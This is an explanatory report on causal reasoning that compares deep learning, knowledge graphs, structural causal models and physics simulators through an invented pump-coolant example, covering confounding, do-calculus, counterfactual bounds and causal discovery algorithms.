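# Deep learning, knowledge graphs, structural causal models and physics-based models compared for causal reasoning

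## What is a causal question, and which four kinds of model try to answer it?

Causal reasoning means working out which conditions lead to an outcome, what an action would change, and whether a past event would have gone differently under other circumstances. This report compares four kinds of model that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use for it. A neural network is a large adjustable formula that an algorithm fits to data. A knowledge graph is a store of separately stated facts. A structural causal model is a diagram of causes with an equation for each variable. A physics engine is a program that uses written equations to compute how a physical state changes over time.

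An invented case shows why the task is harder than ordinary prediction. A company runs a fleet of cooled pumps. Load is high in half of all operating periods and low in the other half. Operators can switch on extra coolant, and they do so in 80% of high-load periods but only 20% of low-load ones. At high load, pumps fail in 30% of periods with the extra coolant on and in 50% with it off. At low load the rates are 5% and 10%. Over 1,000 periods the company's logs would look like this:

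| | Coolant on | Coolant off |
|---|---|---|
| High load | 120 failures in 400 periods (30%) | 50 failures in 100 periods (50%) |
| Low load | 5 failures in 100 periods (5%) | 40 failures in 400 periods (10%) |
| All periods | 125 failures in 500 periods (25%) | 90 failures in 500 periods (18%) |

Coolant protects these pumps. The two rows above the bottom one show that at either load, the pumps fail less often with coolant on. The bottom row makes coolant look harmful because it combines the two loads, and four-fifths of the periods with coolant were high-load periods, against one-fifth of those without. Working out how much coolant protects the pumps takes a further calculation.

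Load is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. High load prompts operators to switch on the coolant and also breaks pumps. Confounding can also make something look better than it is. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe a job-training program whose entrants tend to have more schooling or stronger motivation. Such people are more likely to find work whether or not they enroll, so simply comparing entrants with everyone else overstates the training's effect.

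### Three kinds of question

Association is about what we observe together. If an engineer knows only that a pump's coolant is on, the pump has a 25% chance of failing. Statisticians write this as P(failure | coolant = on), where the bar means "given that we observe". This is the right number for deciding how many repair crews to keep on call, even though a confounder affects it.

Intervention is about what happens if we act. If the company orders the coolant turned on in every period, whatever the load, the failure rate is P(failure | do(coolant = on)). The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, as opposed to observing that X equals x. In the pump case, seeing the coolant on raises the probability of high load from 50% to 80%, but ordering it on leaves that probability at 50%, because the order is not evidence about the load.

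Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes the same point with a garden sprinkler in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of his book *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009). Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can infer neither. Pearl represents the action of turning it on by deleting only the link from season to sprinkler. He had earlier written this kind of action as set(X = x) in *A Causal Calculus for Statistical Research* (1995).

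The two questions call for different records. The pump logs are observational data, which record a system left to run. Interventional data record a system in which somebody deliberately set something. If the company tossed a coin for each pump in each period to decide on coolant, load would no longer influence coolant, and a plain comparison of failure rates would estimate the effect of the order directly. Much real data falls between these extremes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes data collected passively while conditions shift or unknown interventions take place. The pump logs would be data of this sort if a new supervisor with different coolant habits arrived and nobody recorded the change. Collecting more of the same observational logs does not make up for the lack of interventions, and this limit has been proved mathematically.

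A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. Pump 17 ran at high load on Tuesday with its coolant off, and failed. Would it have failed with the coolant on? An insurer or a court might well ask this. Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that civil liability depends on whether the injury would probably have occurred but for the defendant's action.

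A counterfactual question differs from an intervention question in more than tense. Its answer has to use what actually happened, which gives information about the hidden circumstances of the case. Wang and colleagues show this with an example from a 2017 textbook by Peters and others. Somebody offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. On average, guessing heads rather than tails makes no difference, so the interventional effect of the guess is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, the coin must have come up tails, so guessing tails would have won you $10,000.

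Experiments settle interventional questions but often leave counterfactual ones open. Pearl imagines a very large drug trial in which half the treated patients and half the untreated patients die. One patient, Joe, took the drug and died. The trial results are equally consistent with two possibilities. The drug may do nothing, in which case Joe would have died anyway. Or it may kill everyone who would otherwise have lived and save everyone who would otherwise have died, in which case Joe would have survived without it.

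Some researchers have concluded that such questions have no place in science. In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid argued for keeping to questions that direct tests can answer. Pearl replies in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* that counterfactuals have testable consequences if people's responses to a treatment persist over time. In the imagined trial, the share of dead treated patients who would have lived untreated must then equal the share of untreated survivors who would die if they now took the drug, and the second share can be measured. Persistence is a reasonable assumption for a worn seal, but less so for a patient whose condition changes every month.

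A special kind of trial can measure some counterfactual quantities, as Yang and Bareinboim point out in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (2025). One example is the failure rate, with coolant on, among pumps whose operators would have left it off. The company could measure this by recording each operator's intention and then overriding it at random. No randomized experiment can measure certain other quantities, such as the proportion of pumps that would fail without coolant and survive with it, because no pump can undergo both conditions in the same period.

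The three-level scheme goes back to the same chapter of *Causality*, where Pearl called the levels predictions, interventions and counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, presented it as a hierarchy in which each level requires more detailed information than the one below. Pearl and Mackenzie popularized it as the "ladder of causation" in *The Book of Why* (2018), and credited Alan Turing with the idea of classifying a thinking system by the queries it can answer. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in 2019 that nobody can think causally without thinking counterfactually, so the top two levels are not really separate. He has a point about ordinary speech, where "coolant prevents failures" already implies something about what would happen without it. But the coin example shows that interventional and counterfactual questions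 can have different numerical answers, which is enough reason to keep the two levels separate.

### Four families of model

A neural network trained on the pump logs stores numbers called weights, sometimes billions of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the records as closely as possible. The trained network takes the load, coolant setting and any other readings, and computes a probability of failure. People supply the data, the quantity to predict and the measure of error. Nobody has to state what causes what, which is a large part of the appeal. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that statistical models can learn from observational data alone, including raw images, video and speech. The drawback is that confounders leave spurious correlations among the patterns a network picks up, according to Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023) in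 *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*. They give this as one reason networks struggle under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. A company-wide order to switch on the coolant is such a shift. Pearl concluded in 2018 that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) belongs on the level of association, along with textbook curve-fitting. His argument applies to systems that only optimize some property of observed data. It is weaker against a network that learns from experiments, and Pearl did not address today's language models, which train on text full of causal statements that people wrote.

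A knowledge graph stores facts in the form subject, relation, object. For the fleet it might contain "pump 17, has part, shaft seal", "high load, raises, seal temperature" and "overheating, causes, seal failure". Software answers a query by looking up facts and chaining those that share an item, so it could list every stated route from high load to a broken pump. People define the relations, and either enter the facts themselves or choose the manuals and papers from which a program extracts them. An entry with the relation "causes" records a causal claim, which is a source's statement that one thing causes another and not necessarily an established effect. The entry may not include a rate or probability. The engineer could learn from such a graph that coolant is supposed to prevent overheating, but not why the logs show 25% against 18%.

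A structural causal model (SCM) has a causal graph at its core, which is a diagram whose arrows state which variables are assumed to affect which others directly. To this it adds an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a set of four things: background variables U, modeled variables V, functions F and the distribution P(U). For the pumps, with L for load, C for coolant and Y for failure, the functions are:

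- L ← f_L(U_L)
- C ← f_C(L, U_C)
- Y ← f_Y(L, C, U_Y)

Here U_Y stands for everything else that determines whether a pump fails, such as a bearing nobody inspected. To compute the result of an intervention, an analyst replaces the second line with C ← on and keeps the other two. People have to supply the variables and the arrows. The missing arrows matter most, because each one is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. People can rarely supply the exact functions, and Bareinboim and colleagues call it "essentially hopeless" to obtain a full SCM in many practical settings. Analysts therefore usually work with the graph and some data. They must first establish identification, which means showing that the data are enough to compute the causal quantity under the stated assumptions. Many statisticians do similar work in the language of potential outcomes, where each pump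 has one outcome with coolant and another without, and nobody can observe both. Wang and colleagues find that analysts can in many cases translate between the two languages.

A physics engine takes equations, physical constants and a description of the current state, and repeatedly computes the state a moment later. Schölkopf and colleagues write each step as x(t + dt) = x(t) + dt · f(x(t)), where x is the state, dt a very short time and f the law of change. For a pump, x could include the temperature of the seal, which friction raises and coolant lowers. An engineer would run the program once with coolant and once without, from the same starting state, and compare the results. If the starting state matches pump 17 on Tuesday closely enough, the engineer can also use the comparison to answer the insurer's question. People supply nearly everything: the equations, the dimensions and materials,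 the starting state, and a rule for when a hot seal counts as a failure. Schölkopf and colleagues regard coupled differential equations as the gold standard for modeling natural phenomena, provided the equations describe the actual mechanisms. Equations that only reproduce the observed course of events may have no causal meaning.

Researchers do not always count simulators as causal inference. Gelman (2025), in *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important*, complains that statisticians and economists tend to reserve the term for settings without any model of the mechanism. His example is a model that tracks a drug through several compartments of the body. The model predicts what will happen if the concentration in one compartment rises, so it is causal by any definition.

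These four kinds are ideal types, and working systems mix them. Neural causal models, which Gendron and colleagues cover, combine the SCM framework with deep learning. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained to do a physics engine's job of predicting how a scene or system evolves. Gelman describes studies that estimate the size of an effect without any mechanism and then model its spread from one person or place to another as a process. The standard SCM workflow can also use a neural network. Once the graph has yielded a formula for the answer, researchers still have to estimate the formula's terms from data, and Pearl says that deep learning excels at this.

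### What separates a useful model from a useless one

How useful any of these models is to the pump company depends on what the model needs beforehand, how it scales, whether it answers questions about interventions and counterfactuals, and whether its errors are visible.

The first and third of these tend to conflict, as a table by Schölkopf and colleagues shows. Physical models and SCMs get a "yes" for prediction under fixed conditions, for interventions and for counterfactuals. A causal graph without equations gets a "yes" for the first two, and a purely statistical model only for prediction under fixed conditions. But the statistical model is the only one that gets a "yes" for learning from data, where all the others get question marks. The table has no row for knowledge graphs. Its entries also assume that the model is correct, which is optimistic for a pump whose bearing has not been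 inspected.

Larger causal problems take more computing time and more human labor. An engineer drawing a causal graph has three pairs of variables to consider when there are three variables, but 499,500 when there are 1,000 sensors. The number of possible questions grows even faster. Pearl and Mackenzie estimate that ten yes-or-no variables allow about 30 million queries. That is too many to answer in advance, so a model needs a compact form from which a program can work out the answers.

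The four kinds of model differ in how easily their errors can be detected. A network that has learned the 25% and 18% rates from the pump logs will pass every test on further logs from the same operators, because those logs will show the same rates. If the company reads the figures as the effect of coolant and switches it off everywhere, it will discover the mistake when pumps break. An SCM states its assumptions explicitly, so an engineer can dispute them, but she cannot always test them against data. Pearl points out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of its three variables, as in the pump case, has no testable implications. Engineers can detect a faulty simulation when its temperatures drift from the gauge readings, at least on pumps that have a gauge. An entry in a knowledge graph may be traceable to the manual it came from, but that identifies only the source of the claim,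 not whether it is true.

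## How does a structural causal model answer causal questions?

A structural causal model answers questions by solving its equations again under changed conditions. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) writes the equation for each modeled variable as v_i = f_i(pa_i, u), where u stands for the values of the background factors and pa_i for the values of the variable's parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it in the causal graph. The functions and u together determine the values of all the modeled variables, so all the randomness comes from the probability distribution P(u).

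For the pumps, let U_L, U_C and U_Y be independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One SCM that fits the logs is:

- L ← high if U_L < 0.5, otherwise low
- C ← on if U_C < 0.8 (at high load) or U_C < 0.2 (at low load), otherwise off
- Y ← failure if U_Y < r(L, C), otherwise no failure

The number r(L, C) is the failure rate in the logs for each combination of load and coolant. It is 0.30 at high load with coolant, 0.50 at high load without it, 0.05 at low load with coolant and 0.10 at low load without it. A program that draws three random numbers for each period and works down the list will produce logs like the company's.

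The arrows in these lines are assignments, not equals signs. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), gives the example of a disease x and a symptom y related by the equation y = βx + u. Rearranging this to x = (y − u)/β suggests that the symptom influences the disease. An assignment rules out that reading because it has a direction.

### From the graph to the effect of an action

If the company requires coolant to be on in every period, only the second line of the model changes, to C ← on, and load is still high half the time. The modified model predicts failures in 30% of high-load periods and 5% of low-load periods, or 17.5% overall. With C ← off, it predicts failures in 50% and 10%, or 30% overall. Requiring coolant to be on therefore cuts failures by about two-fifths compared with requiring it to be off, even though pumps with coolant failed more often in the logs (25% against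 18%).

Leaving the other lines unchanged is an assumption, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy. It would fail if operators heard that every pump now had coolant and started running them harder.

The analyst can get the same two figures without knowing any of the equations. If the graph has no loops and the background factors are independent, the joint probability splits into one term per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

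P(l, c, y) = P(l) × P(c | l) × P(y | l, c)

The middle term describes how operators choose the coolant setting. A company-wide order ends that choice, so the analyst deletes the term and sets c to the ordered value:

P(l, y | do(c)) = P(l) × P(y | l, c)

Adding up over the two loads gives the failure rate under the order. In general notation, with X for the action, Y for the outcome and Z for the variable adjusted for, this is the adjustment formula:

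P(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | x, z) P(z)

The adjustment formula gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% with coolant on and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% with coolant off. The raw figures in the logs differ only in the weights. They use P(z | x), how common each load is at a given coolant setting, instead of P(z), how common it is in the whole fleet. Periods with coolant on were 80% high-load, so their raw average is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

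### Choosing what to adjust for

Load works as Z because it is coolant's only parent. Pearl shows that adjusting for all the parents of X is enough when the graph has no loops and the background factors are independent. But the company may not have recorded all the parents, and other variables may work just as well. Under the more general back-door condition, a set of variables Z is suitable for adjustment if it contains no direct or indirect effects of X and blocks every back-door path. A back-door path is a route between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X, and its other arrows can point either way.

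Most variables on a path block it if they are in Z. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst puts it, or one of its effects, into Z. In the pump graph, the only back-door path is coolant ← load → failure, and adjusting for load blocks it.

Adjusting for a variable that coolant affects can hide what coolant does. Suppose coolant prevents failures only by keeping the seals cool. If an engineer compares pumps whose seals were at the same temperature, coolant will appear to make no difference, because the comparison excludes the cooling that prevents failures. *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* calls this masking the causal effect.

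Colliders mislead in a less obvious way, because selecting cases by a shared effect can make its independent causes look related. In Pearl's example, two independent coins become dependent once somebody reports that at least one landed tails, since learning that one is heads then implies that the other is tails. At the pump company, suppose that 10% of the pumps have a vibrating bearing, whether or not coolant is on, and that an inspector visits every pump that has coolant on or is vibrating. Among the inspected pumps, 10% of those with coolant on are vibrating, compared with all of those with coolant off. An engineer who looked only at inspection reports would conclude that coolant prevents bearing trouble.

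Adjusting for a variable can create bias even if it was recorded before the coolant decision. For example, last week's alarm count could reflect both a cautious operator, who also uses more coolant, and a worn bearing, which also leads to failure. The alarm count is then a collider, and adjusting for it creates a bias where there was none. Pearl therefore warns against the common habit of adjusting for as many pre-treatment measurements as possible.

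### When no adjustment is possible

Sometimes no recorded variable blocks the back-door path, and the effect is still computable. Suppose nobody recorded the load, but each pump has a flow meter. Flow is good in 90% of the periods with the coolant switch on and, because of leaky valves, in 10% of those with it off. Load influences the operators' use of the switch but not the flow directly, and the switch affects failures only through the flow. If the true failure rates at each load and switch setting are the same as before, the logs would show these rates:

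| | Switch on | Switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Good flow | 22.9% fail | 9.0% fail |
| Poor flow | 44.1% fail | 19.0% fail |

Nothing confounds the switch and the flow, so the 90% and 10% are already causal. The back-door path between flow and failure runs through the switch, so adjusting for the switch blocks it. The switch was on half the time, so the adjustment weights its two settings equally, giving 15.9% failures if good flow is forced and 31.6% if poor flow is forced. Combining the two steps gives a failure rate of 0.9 × 15.9% + 0.1 × 31.6% = 17.5% if the switch is ordered on, and 30% if it is ordered off. These match the earlier answers, although the logs used here contain no load data. Pearl calls this the front-door procedure.

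Do-calculus generalizes such derivations. It consists of three rules for rewriting an expression, each valid when the graph, with certain arrows removed, implies an independence:

- An analyst may add or drop an observation, so that P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y and Z are independent given X and W once the arrows into X are gone.
- An analyst may exchange an action for an observation, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if the same independence holds once the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z are gone.
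- An analyst may add or drop an action, so that P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if the same independence holds once the arrows into X are gone, along with the arrows into those members of Z that do not lead to W.

The aim is to derive an expression without "do", which can be estimated from ordinary logs. For the pumps, ordinary probability gives P(y | do(c)) as the sum over l of P(y | do(c), l) P(l | do(c)). The exchange rule turns the first factor into P(y | c, l), because load is the only link between coolant and failure once the arrow from coolant to failure is removed. The rule for dropping actions turns the second factor into P(l), because load and coolant are independent once the arrow into coolant is removed. The result is the adjustment formula again.

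In 2006 Huang and Valtorta, in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, and separately Shpitser and Pearl, proved that these rules are complete. If the rules cannot remove every "do" from the expression for an effect, the graph and the observational data do not determine that effect without further assumptions. Fast algorithms can find the formula or report that none exists. Pearl wrote in 2012 that these results settled the problem mathematically.

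That is true when one dataset covers all the observed variables, which is the problem he had in mind. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, proved that completeness fails for arbitrary collections of partial datasets. In their counterexample, a hidden factor affects X and Z, X affects W, and Z affects T. One dataset records X with Z, another X with T, and a third Z with W. The question is how often W and T take particular values together, which involves no intervention. The three datasets determine the answer, but finding it requires solving a system of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions that all give the same answer. Do-calculus and the standard rules of probability only add, subtract, multiply and divide the observed probabilities, and no single formula of that kind works for every model. A company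 whose sensors never all ran at once could have this problem.

Do-calculus also applies to using results from one place in another. Pearl gives the example of applying the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, the analyst combines the effect at each age in Los Angeles with the mix of ages in New York. Similarly, suppose a second pump site runs at high load 90% of the time, and its pumps respond as the original fleet does at any given load. The expected failure rate there is 27.5% with coolant forced on and 46% with it forced off.

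### Would pump 17 have survived?

An SCM answers the insurer's question about pump 17, which failed at high load with its coolant off, in three steps:

1. Infer the background factors. A failure at high load without coolant means that U_Y was below 0.5. Before the failure it could have been anywhere from 0 to 1, and now it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.
2. Change the equation. The line for coolant becomes C ← on.
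3. Recompute the outcome. With coolant at high load, the pump fails if U_Y is below 0.3. That covers three-fifths of the remaining range, so the pump would have failed anyway with probability 60% and survived with probability 40%.

If an engineer knew that U_Y was 0.42, the model would predict with certainty that the pump survives with coolant.

However, the 40% depends on a detail of the failure equation that can't be checked against any data. Suppose that at high load with coolant on, pumps fail when U_Y is above 0.7 rather than below 0.3. The failure rate is still 30%, so every log and randomized trial would look the same. But pump 17 had a U_Y below 0.5, so under this model it would certainly have survived.

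To see the full range of possibilities, think of 100 pumps at high load, sorted by how each would respond to both settings. Experiments show that 50 fail without coolant and 30 fail with it. All three columns below fit those totals:

| Pumps per 100 at high load | Coolant never causes a failure | Coolant causes as many failures as possible | The two responses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail either way | 30 | 0 | 15 |
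| Fail only without coolant | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Fail only with coolant | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Survive either way | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Chance that pump 17 would have survived | 40% | 100% | 70% |

Pump 17 is one of the 50 that fail without coolant. Coolant would have saved at least 20 of those 50 and possibly all of them, so even perfect experiments place the probability that it would have saved pump 17 only between 40% and 100%. Tian and Pearl derived the general limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). They apply to the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. If a is the failure rate without coolant, b is the rate with it, and there is no confounding, the lower limit is (a − b)/a, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is the smaller of a and 1 − b, divided by a. These limits are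 sharp, meaning that narrowing them requires a further assumption.

The best-known such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that coolant never causes a failure in a pump that would otherwise have survived. If monotonicity holds, the answer is exactly 40%, the lower limit. The data can contradict monotonicity but cannot confirm it, and the assumption would be false if cold fluid sometimes made a pump fail by cracking a hot seal.

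This matters to the insurer if liability requires that coolant would more probably than not have saved the pump. A probability of 40% is then too low and 70% is enough, so the case depends on something no experiment can settle. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether the risk with the exposure is more than double the risk without it. That test is conservative, because without confounding a doubled risk guarantees a probability of at least 50%, while a smaller ratio does not rule out a probability that high. For pump 17 the ratio is 50 to 30, or about 1.7.

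Combining experiments with logs can help when neither is informative alone. Suppose nobody knows what load pump 17 was under. Then the logs alone, or a trial alone, would be consistent with any probability from 0 to 100% that coolant would have prevented the failure. But 21.5% of all periods in the logs ended in failure, against 17.5% in a trial with coolant always on, and 9% of all logged periods had no coolant and ended in failure. From these figures, Tian and Pearl's formula gives a lower limit of (21.5 − 17.5)/9, or about 44%.

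*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) shows that two models can fit every experiment and still disagree widely about what would have happened to one patient at a different dose. In an invented trial, a patient called Alice took a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5, which is below average for that dose. One model assumes that she would be equally far below average at any dose, so her score at a dose of 6 would have been about 6.9. Another assumes that patients who do badly on low doses do well on high ones, which gives a score of about 12.6. De Lara accepts that the choice between them is arbitrary, and proposes a form of model in which analysts can state and change this choice without altering the part that experiments can test. That seems a fair response to Dawid's complaint that such counterfactuals are "metaphysical", though the insurer still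 cannot test which answer is right.

In the SCMs so far, whether a pump fails is settled once U_Y is known. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, allow for chance that remains even after every cause is known. If load and coolant are the only causes of failure and the rest is pure chance, we learn nothing from Tuesday's failure about whether the pump would have survived with coolant. The probability that it would have survived is then 70%, the survival rate of cooled pumps at high load. If there is also a hidden cause, such as an uninspected bearing, the limits are again 40% and 100%.

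Watson and Beckers also find monotonicity much more demanding in this setting. It requires that, for every possible state of the bearing, failure is either certain without coolant or impossible with it. They suggest assuming only that coolant never raises the chance of failure, whatever the hidden state. Their formula then gives a range of 40% to 77.5% for the high-load pumps.

### What people must supply, and how it goes wrong

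Calculating the 17.5% required a list of variables, a causal graph, and logs containing periods both with and without coolant at each load. It also required the assumption that the list includes every common cause of coolant and failure. It did not require specifying the equations or the strength of any effect beforehand. Pearl explains that an arrow in the graph means only that one variable may influence another, and the influence may turn out to be zero. Causal discovery algorithms can sometimes infer part of the graph from data, but they need their own assumptions.

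A single wrong arrow can reverse the advice. Suppose operators run pumps harder because they have coolant, rather than choosing coolant in response to load. The arrow then goes from coolant to load, and the logs fit this graph as well as the original one. Under the new graph, the same 1,000 periods imply that switching coolant on raises the share of high-load periods from 20% to 80%, and with it the failure rate from 18% to 25%. The raw failure rates would then show the correct effect of switching coolant on, and adjusting for load would be a mistake.

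A hidden confounder can distort the estimate just as much. For example, new pumps might fail in 20% of high-load periods and worn pumps in 60%, with or without coolant. Operators might use coolant in 92% of the new pumps' high-load periods but only 57% of the worn pumps'. The logs would again show about 30% failures with coolant and 50% without, so coolant would appear to prevent failures even after adjusting for load, although it has no effect.

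The results described so far are for graphs without loops, so feedback causes a different problem. Consider a thermostat with two rules: the seal is hot exactly when the coolant is off, and the coolant is on exactly when the seal is hot. If the seal is hot, the coolant is on, so the seal is not hot. If the seal is not hot, the coolant is off, so the seal is hot. No pair of values satisfies both rules. A common remedy is to use separate variables for each moment, so that temperature at noon affects coolant at 12:01, but this requires frequent enough readings. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) develops a theory for models with loops, and other researchers have derived SCMs from differential equations.

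The pumps may also affect one another, which statisticians call interference. If they share a coolant supply, turning on coolant for every pump lowers the pressure at each one. The 17.5% comes from periods when only about half the fleet was drawing coolant, so it would be too optimistic. Wang and colleagues give the example of vaccines, where a person's risk of infection depends on whether the neighbors had the shot. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) distinguishes three mechanisms, including direct interference, where one individual's treatment affects another's outcome. Analysts can draw such influences into the graph, but the number of cases grows quickly. A pump on its own has two possible outcomes to compare, one for each coolant setting, while a pump that shares a line with nine others has 1,024. Analysts can reduce this number by assuming that pumps affect only those on the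 same line. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) points out that the true pattern of influence may be unknown, and that the model is misspecified if it leaves out units that matter.

Finally, a variable may not correspond to any definite action. The standard example, which Wang and colleagues repeat, is the effect of obesity on heart disease. Surgery, dieting and illness all lower a person's weight, but there is no reason to expect them to affect the heart in the same way, so do(not obese) has no single meaning. "Coolant on" is ambiguous in the same way if some operators open the valve fully and others only a little. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, some epidemiologists would restrict causal claims to factors that people can intervene on. A blog review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), goes further and expresses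 doubt that the do operator makes sense as a general construct. This doubt is more serious for obesity or social class than for a valve.

### What defenders reply

Pearl argues that the advantage of an SCM's graph is transparency; defenders of SCMs do not claim that the graph is always right. Anyone who reads the company's logs as evidence about coolant is assuming something about why operators used it, and a graph makes that assumption explicit. Drawing the graph also requires judgments that a maintenance engineer can make. She may well know whether operators look at the load gauge before touching the valve, but she is less likely to have a view on whether coolant use is independent of potential outcomes conditional on load, which is the form the question takes in the potential-outcomes approach.

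Larger graphs can also be tested to some extent. Suppose the company adds the work shift to its graph, connected only by an arrow to coolant. Then among periods with the same load and coolant setting, day and night shifts should have equal failure rates. If night-shift pumps fail more often, something in the graph is wrong, though the test does not show which arrow.

Analysts who trust no graph can still compute bounds on the failure rate. In the logs, coolant was on in half of all periods, with 12.5% of all periods having coolant on and ending in failure. If the company ordered coolant on everywhere, the failure rate would be 12.5% if coolant prevented every failure in the other half, and 62.5% if every pump in that half failed despite it. If the company ordered coolant off, the range would be 9% to 59%. Both ranges are correct whatever confounders exist, but they are too wide to show whether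 coolant helps.

Bounds are more useful when the decision does not need an exact number. Watson and Beckers give a medical example in which 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it. A cautious doctor treats only if the probability of benefit is more than three times the probability of harm, which here means a probability of harm below 14%. Trial and observational data together put the probability of harm between 0 and 16%, so the doctor cannot yet decide. If the treatment never lowers any patient's chance of recovery, whatever the hidden state, the upper limit falls to 11.5% and the doctor can treat. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives similar bounds for treatments and outcomes with more than two values.

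Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a suspected confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example of worn pumps, wear would have to triple the failure rate and cut coolant use from 92% to 57% to account for the whole benefit at high load. An engineer can judge whether that is plausible. Watson and Beckers similarly cap how far any hidden factor can shift the probability of treatment. They tried this on a model fitted to a Michigan trial of a job-search program for unemployed workers, treating the participants' initial level of depression as the hidden factor. With the cap at its true value of 1.25 percentage points, the ranges for the probabilities of causation were about 40% narrower than without a cap. The data ruled out caps below about 0.6 points, including a cap of zero, the usual assumption of no confounding. But the data cannot show that a cap is high enough,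 and if it is too low, the resulting range may not contain the true answer. Watson and Beckers recommend reporting results for a series of caps so that readers can see how much the results depend on the choice.

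## Can causal graphs be found and used when there are thousands of variables?

For a company with thousands of sensors, finding the causal graph is by far the hardest of three tasks. The company must also decide whether the graph and the logs determine the effect it wants to know, and then estimate that effect. The second task, called identification, is fast once the graph is known, because the running time of the standard algorithms grows only polynomially with the number of variables. The work needed for estimation depends mostly on the number of records and adjustment variables, and current methods can handle large numbers of both.

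### How many graphs fit the same logs

Three variables can form 25 different causal graphs without loops, five can form 29,281, and ten can form about 4.2 × 10^18. A computer checking a billion graphs per second would need about 130 years to check all the ten-variable graphs, so every practical method has to skip nearly all of them.

Collecting more logs does not narrow the list to one graph, because many graphs imply the same independences. For example, load → coolant → temperature and load ← coolant ← temperature both imply that load and temperature are independent among periods with the same coolant setting. Two graphs are equivalent in this sense if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among those whose two causes have no arrow between them.

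The 25 three-variable graphs fall into 11 such equivalence classes. The largest class contains the six graphs that connect every pair, including the original pump graph. This is why the pump logs could not show whether load affects coolant or coolant affects load. With ten variables, the class of graphs that connect every pair has 3.6 million members.

Extra assumptions about the equations can break these ties. If all effects are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve, a family of methods called LiNGAM can infer the direction of each arrow from the data.

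### Three ways to search

Constraint-based methods test for independences and rule out graphs that conflict with them. The best known is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991. Suppose the company adds the work shift to its logs, and shift affects only the operators' use of coolant. The true arrows are then shift → coolant, load → coolant, load → failure and coolant → failure. Given enough logs, PC finds them as follows:

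1. Connect all six pairs of variables, without directions.
2. Test each pair for independence, first overall, then among periods that match on one other variable, then on two. Delete the connection if any test finds independence. Shift and load are independent overall. Shift and failure are independent among periods with the same load and coolant setting. Four connections remain.
3. Find the colliders. Shift and load each connect to coolant but not to each other, and they are independent when coolant is left out of the test. Only arrows from both into coolant fit this pattern.
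4. Work out the remaining directions by elimination. An arrow from failure to coolant would make another collider, which the tests have ruled out, so coolant → failure. An arrow from failure to load would then complete a loop, so load → failure.

Recording the shift therefore determines the direction of the arrow between load and coolant. But PC assumes that the logs include every common cause. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. If operators used coolant so skillfully that pumps failed equally often at high and low load, PC would delete the real arrow from load to failure.

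If no variable has more than q neighbors, the number of tests the PC algorithm needs grows at worst as the number of variables to the power q + 2. Thousands of variables are therefore manageable only if each has few neighbors. Errors also accumulate. With 1,000 sensors, a test that wrongly reports dependence 1% of the time can leave up to 5,000 unrelated pairs connected after the first round. Later rounds delete some of these, but each extra test could also delete a real connection.

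Score-based methods score each graph, rewarding fit and penalizing complexity. A common score is the log-likelihood minus (k/2) log n, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of records. Greedy equivalence search (GES), which David Chickering analyzed in 2002, starts with no arrows. It repeatedly adds the arrow that raises the score most until no addition raises it, then deletes arrows in the same way. It searches over equivalence classes instead of individual graphs, so it doesn't compare graphs that must have the same score. Chickering proved that GES ends in the correct class given unlimited data and assumptions like PC's.

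Finding the best-scoring graph for a finite dataset is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Algorithms can still handle very large graphs in easier cases. In 2017, Ramsey and colleagues ran a parallel version of GES on simulated data with a million variables, but the graphs were sparse and the equations were linear.

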